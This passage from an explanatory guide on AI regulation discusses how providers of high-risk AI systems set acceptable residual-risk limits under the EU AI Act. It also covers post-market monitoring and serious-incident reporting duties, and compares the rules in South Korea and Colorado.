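Providers that set the criteria must also defend them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions about how a provider defines acceptable residual risk, what risk remains for each hazard and overall, and why the provider could not feasibly eliminate it. A provider that can't answer these questions will have trouble with an authority even if its system has never hurt anyone. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers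 the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the 2026 amendments mainly bought time.

But two careful companies can answer the same questions very differently. Suppose both sell triage systems like the one in the earlier example, where each percentage point on the miss rate adds one serious injury a year. The first decides that it can defend one injury a year, so it accepts a miss rate of at most 1%. The second estimates that nurses working alone would cause 12 injuries a year, accepts anything below that, and launches with a miss rate of 10% and an expected 10 injuries a year. Both criteria are objective and documented, and both have some basis in what society accepts, but the second company's patients face ten times the risk.

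The second company also has a financial reason to prefer its method, since a looser limit is cheaper to meet. It records its reasoning in technical documentation that authorities can demand but hospitals normally don't see, so a hospital may never learn that a competitor set a stricter limit.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) discusses a similar problem among developers of the most advanced models. It finds that methods for accepting or rejecting a system's overall risk remain underdeveloped, and suggests that applying thresholds consistently, as aviation does, could help. Those developers fall under the chapter on general-purpose models, but the comparison with aviation applies at least as well to triage, where many companies will sell products for the same task.

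The objection is most serious for systems that providers assess alone. A notified body sees products from several companies and can ask why one company accepts ten times as much risk as another. This check is imperfect because providers choose and pay their notified body. Providers assess recruitment software themselves, so nobody can make that comparison until an authority investigates.

Regulators could reduce the differences without setting a limit for every use by requiring providers of similar systems to report the same few figures, such as missed heart attacks per 100,000 patients, and publish each provider's limit beside its results. Hospitals could already ask for this information when they invite bids. The comparison would show which limits were unusually loose and give assessors better evidence of what society accepts than each company's own account.

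### After release

Providers must keep checking their judgement that the residual risk is acceptable against how the system performs in use. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, following a written monitoring plan. The amendments dropped a compulsory template for this plan, and the Commission must instead publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

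Some failures also require a report to the authorities. A serious incident is one in which a fault directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires the provider to report an incident once it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of medical devices must report deaths and injuries under device law, which has similar deadlines, and Article 73 requires them to report only breaches of fundamental-rights duties.

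A bad draft that a nurse catches is not a serious incident, so serious-incident reports cover very few of the bad drafts that the guardrail misses. The monitoring plan has to include a way to find the others, such as a regular review of randomly selected drafts.

The provider also may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later search for the cause before it informs the authorities. Before changing anything, the triage company should save a copy of the exact model, guardrail and threshold in use.

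A reported injury doesn't prove that the system breaks the law, because the company may have predicted and accepted some injuries. Under Article 20, if the company has reason to think the system no longer conforms, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities and any notified body involved.

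The company's own estimate can help it decide when it has reached that point. It expected 0.32 serious injuries a year. If injuries occur independently, the chance of seeing at least a given number in one year is:

| Serious injuries in a year | Chance if the estimate is right |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 27% |
| 2 or more | 4% |
| 3 or more | 0.4% |

One injury is compatible with the estimate, though the company should still find out how it happened. Three injuries would be strong evidence that the true risk is higher than the one the company accepted. A single injury could also show this if it revealed a hazard the company had not considered, such as a drug interaction that the guardrail never catches. The company should decide before launch what would make it reassess the risk, since afterwards it will be tempted to explain each injury as bad luck.

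Under Article 43, a repair requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", which broadly means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Raising the threshold within a range that the notified body has already examined would probably not count. Replacing the language model probably would, unless the company had planned for the replacement and described the tests the new model would have to pass.

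### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also imposes special duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Companies must plan how they will manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users and have people supervise the system. Like the EU's law, the Act sets no acceptable failure rate, but its penalties are far smaller. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach faces a fine of at most 30 million won (less than €20,000). The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

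Colorado has moved away from the European approach. Its 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and users to run a risk management programme. Lawmakers postponed that law and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Under the new law, which applies from 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system plays a material part in a decision about them, such as one on a job or a loan. After an unfavourable decision, people can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The new law won't require companies to judge whether a system's overall residual risk is acceptable.
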